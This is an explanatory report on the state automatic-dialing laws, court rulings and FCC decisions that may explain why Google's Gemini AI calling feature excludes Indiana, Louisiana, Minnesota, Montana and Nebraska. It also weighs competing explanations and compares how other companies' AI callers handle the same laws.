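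Callers may not contact certain recipients, including hospitals, nursing homes, police and fire services, and customers who have asked for an unlisted number. Callers must also give a telephone number, and Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Prohibited practices* (2023) requires that a person who can explain the calls answer it promptly during business hours.

Louisiana's exceptions are broader than those in the other four states. The Louisiana Revised Statutes exempt calls the subscriber has requested, debt collection calls, appointment reminders, calls to existing customers, and calls by charities to people who have given or expressed interest in giving. They also exempt callers with a pre-existing business relationship and callers who use a live operator and hang up if the recipient isn't interested.

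Louisiana also requires a permit from its Public Service Commission. Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Registration with the commission; bond* (2006) required the caller to provide a $10,000 surety bond, which is a guarantee from an insurer or similar company, and to name an agent in the state who could accept legal papers. The requirement applied to anyone using the equipment to call Louisiana numbers, and there was no separate rule for calls to businesses.

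### Montana

Montana treats unlawful automated calls as a crime against public order. Montana Code Annotated's *Unlawful automated telephone solicitation* (2024) prohibits playing recorded messages to offer goods or services for sale, give information about them to solicit a sale, solicit information, gather data or statistics, or promote a political campaign. The law applies to any "dialed number", which would include a restaurant's landline.

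The Montana law covers "soliciting information," which makes it much broader than its title suggests. A recorded survey can fall under the ban even if the caller has nothing to sell.

A caller can avoid the ban by having a live operator get permission before the recording starts. Unlike Minnesota and Indiana, Montana has no general exception for recipients who agreed in advance. It does allow automated messages that update buyers on their orders, respond to someone's inquiry, or provide relevant information when there is already a business relationship. These exceptions only cover giving information, so a company that needs an answer from an existing customer may still need an operator.

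Montana's maximum fine is $2,500. A 2021 bill, Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 509*, would have set fines of $500 to $10,000 and allowed automated calls in emergencies. It evidently failed, since Montana Code Annotated's *Unlawful Automated Telephone Solicitation* (2026) still has the old fine and lists no amendment since 1991.

Enforcement depends mostly on local prosecutors. In 2017, the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices told residents to take complaints to their county attorney, in a handout whose title includes the words "enforcement is difficult". One reason, according to an official quoted by Yellowstone Public Radio, is that the state can get a phone company to turn off the numbers behind illegal calls, but finding the callers is very hard. A large company that identifies itself at the start of each call would be much easier to find.

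### What the courts decided

Political groups and telephone marketers have repeatedly challenged these laws, mostly on free-speech grounds. Courts upheld Minnesota's and Indiana's laws but struck down Montana's ban on political calls.

#### Patriotic Veterans and the Indiana law

The Indiana Lawyer's *Robo-calls at issue in Indiana courts* called Indiana's law a "little-used 22-year-old state statute" when political callers were fighting it in state and federal court. In an earlier case, *State v. American Family Voices* (2008), the Indiana Supreme Court decided that the law applied to all automated messages, including those unrelated to a sale.

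Patriotic Veterans, an Illinois nonprofit, then asked a federal court for permission to send automated political messages to people in Indiana. In 2011 a trial judge ruled for the group, deciding that the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act overrode Indiana's law for political calls from other states. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision in 2013 and held that the federal law left Indiana free to set stricter rules. Judge Rovner's opinion began with the legislators' belief that most people in Indiana find automated messages annoying.

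The Seventh Circuit settled the remaining question, free speech, in *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* in January 2017. Patriotic Veterans argued that the law's exceptions favored some subjects over others. The court disagreed, because the exceptions depend on who is calling whom. A school district can send parents a recorded message about a snow day or a school election, while a stranger needs consent for either. The court also accepted that unwanted calls take up people's time and attention, and noted that political groups can reach voters in other ways, including live calls.

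#### Gresham and the Minnesota law

The Eighth Circuit upheld Minnesota's law in *Gresham v. Swanson* later that year. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office lists two earlier challenges that also failed, one by a telephone marketer in the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1992 and one by a political candidate in the Eighth Circuit in 1995.

The challengers in *Gresham*, a telephone-solicitation firm and its manager, relied on a 2015 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder for states to defend laws that treat speech differently according to its subject. The Eighth Circuit held that this decision did not undermine its own 1995 ruling. Minnesota's exceptions for schools, employers and existing relationships rest on the idea that the people being called have implicitly agreed to it. The exception for clothing donations was more vulnerable because it depends on the subject of the call, but a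 court could strike it out and leave the consent rule in place.

#### Victory Processing and the Montana law

Victory Processing, a political consulting firm from Michigan, challenged the ban on campaign calls in Montana's list of five purposes. A federal trial judge upheld the ban, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Victory Processing v. Fox* in 2019.

The court agreed that Montana had good reason to protect people's privacy. But the state restricted recorded calls only on certain subjects, including political campaigns, where free speech has its strongest protection. It did not restrict calls on other subjects, which could be just as intrusive. To protect people from unwanted calls, a state needed a rule that fit that aim more closely.

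The ruling struck down only the ban on political calls, although the text remains in the Montana Code. The bans on calls for the other four purposes are still in force. The ban on soliciting information may be open to a similar challenge because it too depends on the subject of the call and is not limited to commerce. Louisiana's law has a similar list, but the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts there.

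The broadest bans have fared best because a state that restricts all automated messages does not have to justify singling out certain subjects.

These cases all involved one-way messages, and the judges mostly weighed the interests of people who wanted to be left alone. The argument about privacy at home would not apply to a restaurant, which publishes its number so that strangers will call. A court would still have to consider the restaurant staff's time.

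### Amendments and opinions on conversational AI

As of early December 2026, none of the five states appears to have amended its automatic-dialing law for conversational AI, and no published opinion from their attorneys general or utility commissions seems to address it. Minnesota's 2023 amendment raised the financial risk for callers without changing the definition of the device.

Legislators have paid more attention to other uses of AI. A tracker by the law firm Orrick lists Indiana laws on computer-generated intimate images and government technology contracts. For Montana, it includes rules on AI-altered election messages and a right to opt out of some automated profiling.

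In *PSC Hosting Nov. 18 Workshop on Autodialer Compliance* (2025), the Nebraska Public Service Commission invited political campaigns and other autodialer users to learn the rules. It still described the older technology, in which calls play recorded messages.

Under the Nebraska commission's rules, a company unsure about the state's law can apply for a permit or registration, and the commission decides whether the company needs one. The commission can also ask for a demonstration, which would let its staff hear the AI hold a conversation before they decide.

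## Why the five states were left out

State laws on automated calls are the most likely reason that Tasks cannot make calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google cited state and local laws when it left these five states out of Duplex in 2019, along with Kentucky and Texas. But Google has not explained the current list, and in 2021 it offered Duplex in four of the five states under much the same laws.

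### What Google has said

*Book a table with the Google Assistant across the country* (Huffman, 2019) announced that Pixel owners in 43 states could use Duplex to reserve restaurant tables. When reporters asked about the other seven states, a Google spokesperson said the company wanted to "carefully respect local/state laws". The spokesperson told Newcomb that Google was working toward full coverage but had no timeline, and The Verge received the same statement.

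Google did not name a law or say that the calls would be illegal in those states. It may only have wanted more time to check.

In 2021, The Verge reported that unspecified local laws were keeping Duplex out of Louisiana, by then the only state without it. Google also said it had launched in some other states by adding features to make the service legal, such as a number that businesses could call back, and in others after waiting for the law to change.

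Google does not appear to have explained in 2025 or 2026 why it left out the five states. Its help page for businesses listed them without a reason in April 2026, and Google had not changed the list by July. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026), a Chicago consultant's advice to shop owners, repeats the list from the November launch post and gives no reason either.

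The earlier statements are still relevant because Tasks uses the same calling system, as Google Research confirmed in November. But they are five and seven years old, and Google has rebuilt much of that system since.

### How the list changed

| State | March 2019 | April 2021 | July 2025 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Excluded | Served | Excluded |
| Kentucky | Excluded | Served | Served |
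| Louisiana | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Minnesota | Excluded | Served | Excluded |
| Montana | Excluded | Served | Excluded |
| Nebraska | Excluded | Served | Excluded |
| Texas | Excluded | Served | Served |

Texas was the first excluded state that Google added. According to Android Police (2019), this happened about a month after the March 2019 announcement. A new feature or a second legal opinion could explain such a quick change more easily than a new law could. Google also had a good reason to start with Texas, which has more people than the five currently excluded states combined.

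It is unclear when Indiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska went back on the list. Android Authority's *What is Google Duplex and how do you use it?* (2024) described Duplex as active in "most of the US" in April 2024, which could mean 45 states or 49. All four were back on the list by July 2025, when Google began calling businesses from Search.

Google may not have removed the five states from an existing service. The 2021 list covered Duplex in Google Assistant, while the 2025 list covered a new feature in Search. Google could have launched the new feature without these states while Duplex still worked there, then reused the new list for Tasks. If so, nobody at Google seems to have publicly explained why the company was more cautious about the new feature.

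### The legal explanation

The calls would break state law only if Google's system is the kind of device these laws cover, the business has not agreed to the call, Google is the caller, and the law applies to enquiries made to businesses. Each of these points is open to dispute, and the answers vary between the five states.

#### Google's system is a covered device

Gemini's voice is synthesized, which fits the definitions in Minnesota and Indiana, and Google's software does the dialing. Those definitions also require the device to select the number, and whether Gemini does depends on the request. In Woodward's minivan example, Gemini picked two dealerships on Google Maps, which looks very much like selecting. If the user names a restaurant, Gemini only has to look up its number.

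Neither state's definition requires a list of numbers or a minimum number of calls. Google could argue that legislators meant machines that call a long list of numbers and play everyone the same recording, whereas Gemini calls one business for one customer, who has approved the number. To accept that argument, a court would have to read such a limit into the law.

Google could also argue that a conversation is not a "message", since Gemini, unlike a recording, can answer a question or accept a different time. This argument would be difficult to make in Minnesota, which defines "message" broadly.

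The argument that state law doesn't cover Gemini's calls would be much stronger in Louisiana, Montana and Nebraska, whose laws mention only recorded messages, because Gemini composes its replies during the call. The opening disclosure might be an exception if Google plays it from a recording. A court could then decide that the law covers the call because of those first few seconds, but it seems more natural to judge the call as a whole.

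The claim is therefore strong in Minnesota and Indiana and doubtful in the other three states. This is a problem for the legal explanation, because Google has excluded Louisiana, one of those three, for longer than any other state.

#### The business has not agreed to the call

In 1992, the FCC reasoned that people who knowingly release their phone numbers have in effect invited calls to those numbers, unless they have said otherwise. By that reasoning, a restaurant that publishes its number has invited customers to call and ask for a table.

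The state laws require more specific consent. In Minnesota, for example, the recipient must have knowingly agreed to the automated message itself. A restaurant that puts its number on its door has agreed to calls in general, but may never have thought about automated ones.

A court would probably not treat the opt-out switch in the Business Profile as knowing consent from an owner who never opened the settings page. Google turned the setting on by default, and Search Engine Land expected many restaurants to learn about the calls only when the first one came. An owner who read the setting and left it on has arguably given permission.

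Minnesota, Indiana and Nebraska have exemptions for existing business relationships, which might help Google more. Gemini calls only verified businesses, and most of them have presumably dealt with Google to claim their listings. Nebraska's definition is so broad that a café might have such a relationship with Google just because it applied to verify its listing.

A regulator might reply that the café contacted Google about its listing, not about reservations for strangers. But the argument is plausible enough that Google must have either rejected it or decided not to rely on it.

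Asking businesses to opt in should satisfy the law in Minnesota and Indiana. Advance consent is not generally enough in Montana or Louisiana, and in Nebraska the obstacle is registration rather than consent.

#### Google is the caller

The user decides that a call should happen, approves the number and benefits from the result, so Google could argue that the user is the caller and Google only supplies the equipment. The FCC considered a similar argument about apps in a 2015 ruling on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

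To decide who had made a call or text, the FCC looked at all the circumstances, including who took the steps needed to place it and whether anyone else was so involved that they should count as having made it too. Two of the apps it considered texted people invitations to join. Glide, a video messaging app, automatically invited the user's contacts, and the FCC decided that Glide was the sender. TextMe sent invitations only after the user tapped a button to invite friends, chose which ones and tapped again to send. The FCC decided that TextMe's users were the senders, even though the company controlled the wording.

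| | Glide | TextMe | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipients | The app | The user | The user, or Gemini with the user's approval |
| Who decides to send or call | The app | The user | The user |
| Who writes the words | The app | The app | Gemini, based on the user's request |
| Who counts as the sender or caller | Glide | The user | Not decided |

Tasks looks more like TextMe because nothing happens until the user approves the brief. YouMail, a third app in the ruling, is even closer in one respect because it automatically texted a reply to people who had called the user. The FCC again treated the user as the sender because the user had set up the replies.

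But Google does much more during a call than any of these apps did. TextMe's part ended once the invitation went out, while Gemini holds the whole conversation and decides whether a counteroffer fits the user's request. On its help page, Google also describes the calls from Search and Maps as its own, with phrases such as "it calls your business to book the appointment". A restaurant that hears Google's name at the start of the call would probably say Google had called.

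The 2015 ruling interprets a federal law, so it would not settle a case in Minnesota or Indiana. A state court could decide that both Google and the user were callers.

If the user alone is the caller, the user may be breaking the law, because the business has not agreed to the automated call. A violation is a crime in Indiana, Nebraska and Montana. Google would be reluctant to offer a free feature that could expose its users to prosecution, however unlikely that is.

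Some users would have a defense in Minnesota and Indiana, where an existing business relationship with the company being called is enough. A driver who asks Gemini to call their regular garage has that relationship, but one looking for a new garage does not.

#### The law covers enquiries to businesses

Most people associate these laws with unwanted sales calls to homes, but Tasks calls businesses, usually for someone who wants to spend money there.

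The laws in Minnesota, Indiana and Nebraska are not limited to sales calls, so a call's purpose makes no difference there. Nebraska's law clearly protects businesses too, and Minnesota's probably does.

The laws in Louisiana and Montana cover calls "soliciting information", which easily includes a question about opening hours. A request for a table fits less well, since the caller mainly wants the restaurant to do something. But Gemini has to ask which times are free before booking, so a strict prosecutor could treat that call as soliciting information too.

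The argument that these laws were not meant to cover Gemini's calls is strongest in Louisiana, whose statute is called the Consumer Telemarketing Protection Act. A judge might reasonably doubt that legislators meant to protect restaurants from calls made for their customers. There is less reason for that doubt in Montana, where the law applies to any dialed number.

### Testing the explanation

The wording of the laws in all five states creates a legal risk for Google, but it does not establish that the calls are illegal in any of them. The risk is clearest in Minnesota and Indiana.

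#### The problem of 2021

According to The Verge, Google's Duplex was making bookings and checking opening hours in Minnesota, Indiana, Montana and Nebraska in 2021. If these laws prohibit such calls, Google should not have been able to make them then.

The reasons Google gave at the time explain only some of this. A call-back number would help Google meet Nebraska's rules, but not the consent requirements in Minnesota and Indiana or the live-operator requirement in Montana. Changes in the law don't explain the rest either, since Indiana and Montana did not change the relevant sections between 2019 and 2021, and Minnesota did not amend its law until 2023.

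Google apparently judged in 2021 that it could make these calls under the laws, but had changed its mind by 2025. The relevant wording of the laws has hardly changed since 2021, so Google's system or its assessment of the risk must have.

Several events could have made Google more cautious. Minnesota's 2023 amendment made violations more expensive. The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices had no direct effect on state laws, but it may have led companies to reread any statute containing the word "synthesized". Google was also adding new kinds of calls, which gave its lawyers a reason to review old decisions. However, none of these events distinguishes all five states from the rest.

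#### States with similar laws

California makes the choice of states harder to explain. Its law on prerecorded messages requires the person who introduces the message to also ask whether the listener agrees to hear it. Yet Google has never excluded California, and VentureBeat reported that San Francisco was one of the four cities where Google first offered Duplex.

Google can argue that California's law covers only prerecorded messages and that Duplex holds a live conversation. It could make the same argument in Louisiana, Montana and Nebraska, so it must see some other difference. California has about twice as many people as the five states combined, which would justify accepting more legal risk there.

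North Dakota is a more serious problem. Its Century Code defines an automatic dialing-announcing device in almost the same words as Minnesota's law, including the word "synthesized", and likewise requires either prior consent or a live operator. The state's supreme court applied the law to automated political polls in 2006. But SlashGear's *Google Duplex Now Lets You Book Restaurants In More US States* lists North Dakota among the 43 states that Duplex served in 2019, and Google does not exclude it today.

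Market size can't explain this difference, since North Dakota has fewer than a million people and Google would lose very little business by excluding it. Google's lawyers may have seen a distinction in another part of the law, received reassurance from the state, or overlooked the law.

#### Mobile phones in the other 45 states

The federal consent rule for calls to mobile phones creates a similar puzzle, because it applies in every state. If Google thinks that a published number and an opt-out setting do not amount to consent in Minnesota, it needs another legal justification for calling a plumber's mobile in Ohio.

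Google may have a defense under federal law. It could check which numbers belong to mobile phones and avoid them, or cite the FCC's views about published numbers and about users as callers. The five states have published nothing similar on conversational AI, so Google would be relying on its own reading of their laws.

#### Why Google might exclude a state anyway

Google has reason to leave a state out if it thinks the risk outweighs the benefit, even if it doesn't believe the calls are illegal there. The five states had about 20 million people at the 2020 census, roughly 6% of the US population, so excluding them removes a small share of Google's potential calls. A single lawsuit, however, could establish that its system is a covered device and encourage similar cases elsewhere.

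This version of the explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that the laws prohibit the calls. It is consistent with the change after 2021, because a company can become more cautious without any change in the law. It also fits Google's quick return to Texas, where it had far more customers to gain. But it doesn't explain North Dakota, and it could be made to fit almost any list of states, so it deserves only moderate confidence.

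### Other possible explanations

#### Recording-consent laws

Google records the calls, and some states require everyone on a call to consent to being recorded. In 2019, the technology news site Inverse reported that Google had told The Verge such laws were the reason for the seven exclusions. But the statement The Verge published mentions only local and state laws in general. The Verge's reporter separately raised recording as a concern about Duplex, and Inverse seems to have combined the two.

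The five excluded states don't match the states with all-party consent rules either. Only Montana appears on a 2018 list of states with such rules. California, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington also generally require everyone's consent, and Google served all of them in 2019, according to SlashGear's list.

Google can usually satisfy these rules by announcing the recording at the start, since staying on the line then normally counts as consent. Montana's law makes an exception for people who have received a warning. Scientific American reported that Duplex in its early years gave the warning only in states that required it, while The Verge described it as a standard part of the opening in 2019. Either practice would have satisfied Montana's law, so recording law doesn't explain any of the five exclusions well.

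#### The loss of human operators

Google could serve four states in 2021 that it could not serve in 2025, possibly because it had used human operators there. The rules in all four states are easier to meet if a live person starts the call, as people in Google's call centers sometimes did in 2019. Operators may have started the calls in these states and then handed them to the software. If Google later stopped using operators, it would have had to stop calling businesses there.

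This is a guess. Google has never described such an arrangement, and its figures are evidence against one. The four states have just under 5% of the US population. If they received a proportionate share of the calls and operators opened all of those calls, at most about 95% of calls nationwide could have been automated. Google put the automated share at 99% in October 2020.

Google may have added some of the states after October 2020, or used operators only for bookings, which were probably a small fraction of all Duplex calls. But Louisiana also exempts calls with a live operator, so using operators should have worked there too, and Google still left it out.

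#### New laws on AI

State AI laws probably don't explain the exclusions. Google offers the calls in California, Utah and Maine, which all have AI disclosure laws, and it had already excluded these five states in 2019, before most state AI laws existed.

### Other companies' AI callers

Meta's Muse has been able to call US businesses for paying subscribers throughout the country since November, although these laws might be expected to deter Google's competitors if they deter Google. Neither *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) nor *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Qureshi, 2026) mentions any excluded states. Qureshi reports that the service is unavailable to users in Canada, but Blake had found in September that it worked there.

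Two short news reports could easily leave out a list of five states. If Muse does work in all of them, Meta may read the laws differently or accept a risk that Google won't. Meta would also be taking that risk for far fewer users, since Muse's cheapest plan with calls costs $20 a month and Tasks is free.

The evidence about Call for Me is somewhat better. Blake details the conditions in Google's support document and lists no excluded states, and Oberoi doesn't mention any either. Google extended the feature to the Pixel 10 in November, and Keverenge says only that it is available to eligible Pixel owners in the US.

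If Call for Me works in Minnesota while Tasks does not, the most likely explanation is a difference in who counts as the caller. Call for Me uses the customer's own phone and number, so the customer has a much stronger claim to be the caller than in Tasks. The voice is just as synthetic, and the business has agreed to no more than it has with Tasks. This would mean Google is comfortable with a call it does not make itself, even though a strict reading of the law might put its customer at risk.

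Keverenge reports that Grok Bot can also call US businesses, as well as individuals who have consented, which suggests that its makers think consent is required only for private people. Anthropic's Claude can make calls through outside services such as AgentPhone, and the startup Instinct offers calls through its Concierge service. The report doesn't indicate whether these services exclude any states either. When Claude calls through AgentPhone, AgentPhone might also count as the caller, since it, the user and Anthropic all have some part in the call.

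### A Chicago customer and a shop in Gary

Near a state line, the effect of the exclusion depends on whose location Google checks. Gary, Indiana, is about 30 miles from downtown Chicago, and many people live on one side of the state line and shop on the other. The table shows which calls would go through under three possible rules.

| User | Shop | If only the shop's state counts | If only the user's state counts | If both count |
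|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Chicago | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicago | Gary | No | Yes | No |
| Gary | Chicago | Yes | No | No |
| Gary | Gary | No | No | No |

Reports have made different assumptions about whether the exclusion depends on the user's location or the business's. In 2019, Newcomb wrote of phones located in the excluded states, and the writer at Android Police complained about missing out as a Minnesota resident, so both assumed that it depended on the user's location. Rosenberg assumes that it depends on the business's location, assuring Chicago shops that they can receive the calls because Illinois is not on the list. PYMNTS took the 2025 exclusion to apply to both users and businesses in the listed states.

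If automatic-dialing laws explain the exclusions, the business's location should determine whether a call is blocked. These laws protect whoever receives the call, and states apply them to out-of-state callers, such as the Illinois group that fought Indiana's law. Google would need to block a Chicago user from having Gemini call a florist in Gary, because that would be an automated call into Indiana. It would not have the same reason to block a call from a Gary user to a Chicago florist.

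Google may block that call anyway, because a rule that covers both the user and the business is simpler to explain, and safer if the user counts as a caller. An Indiana prosecutor would also find it easier to pursue someone who lives in Indiana. But if Google checked only the user's location, the Chicago user could reach the Gary florist. The legal explanation would then be hard to defend, because Google would be allowing calls that Indiana's law covers.

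Anyone in Chicago could run most of this test by asking Gemini to call a verified shop in Gary. A refusal would fit two of the three rules. Asking Gemini from Gary to call a shop in Chicago would distinguish those two rules. Nobody appears to have published the result of either call.

Some calls would be hard to assign to one state under any of these rules. A plumber in Gary, Indiana, may use a mobile phone with a Chicago area code and answer it while working in Illinois. A chain may send calls for its Gary branch to a call center in Ohio. Google has the address on the business's listing, so it probably checks that, but the person who answers could be in another state.
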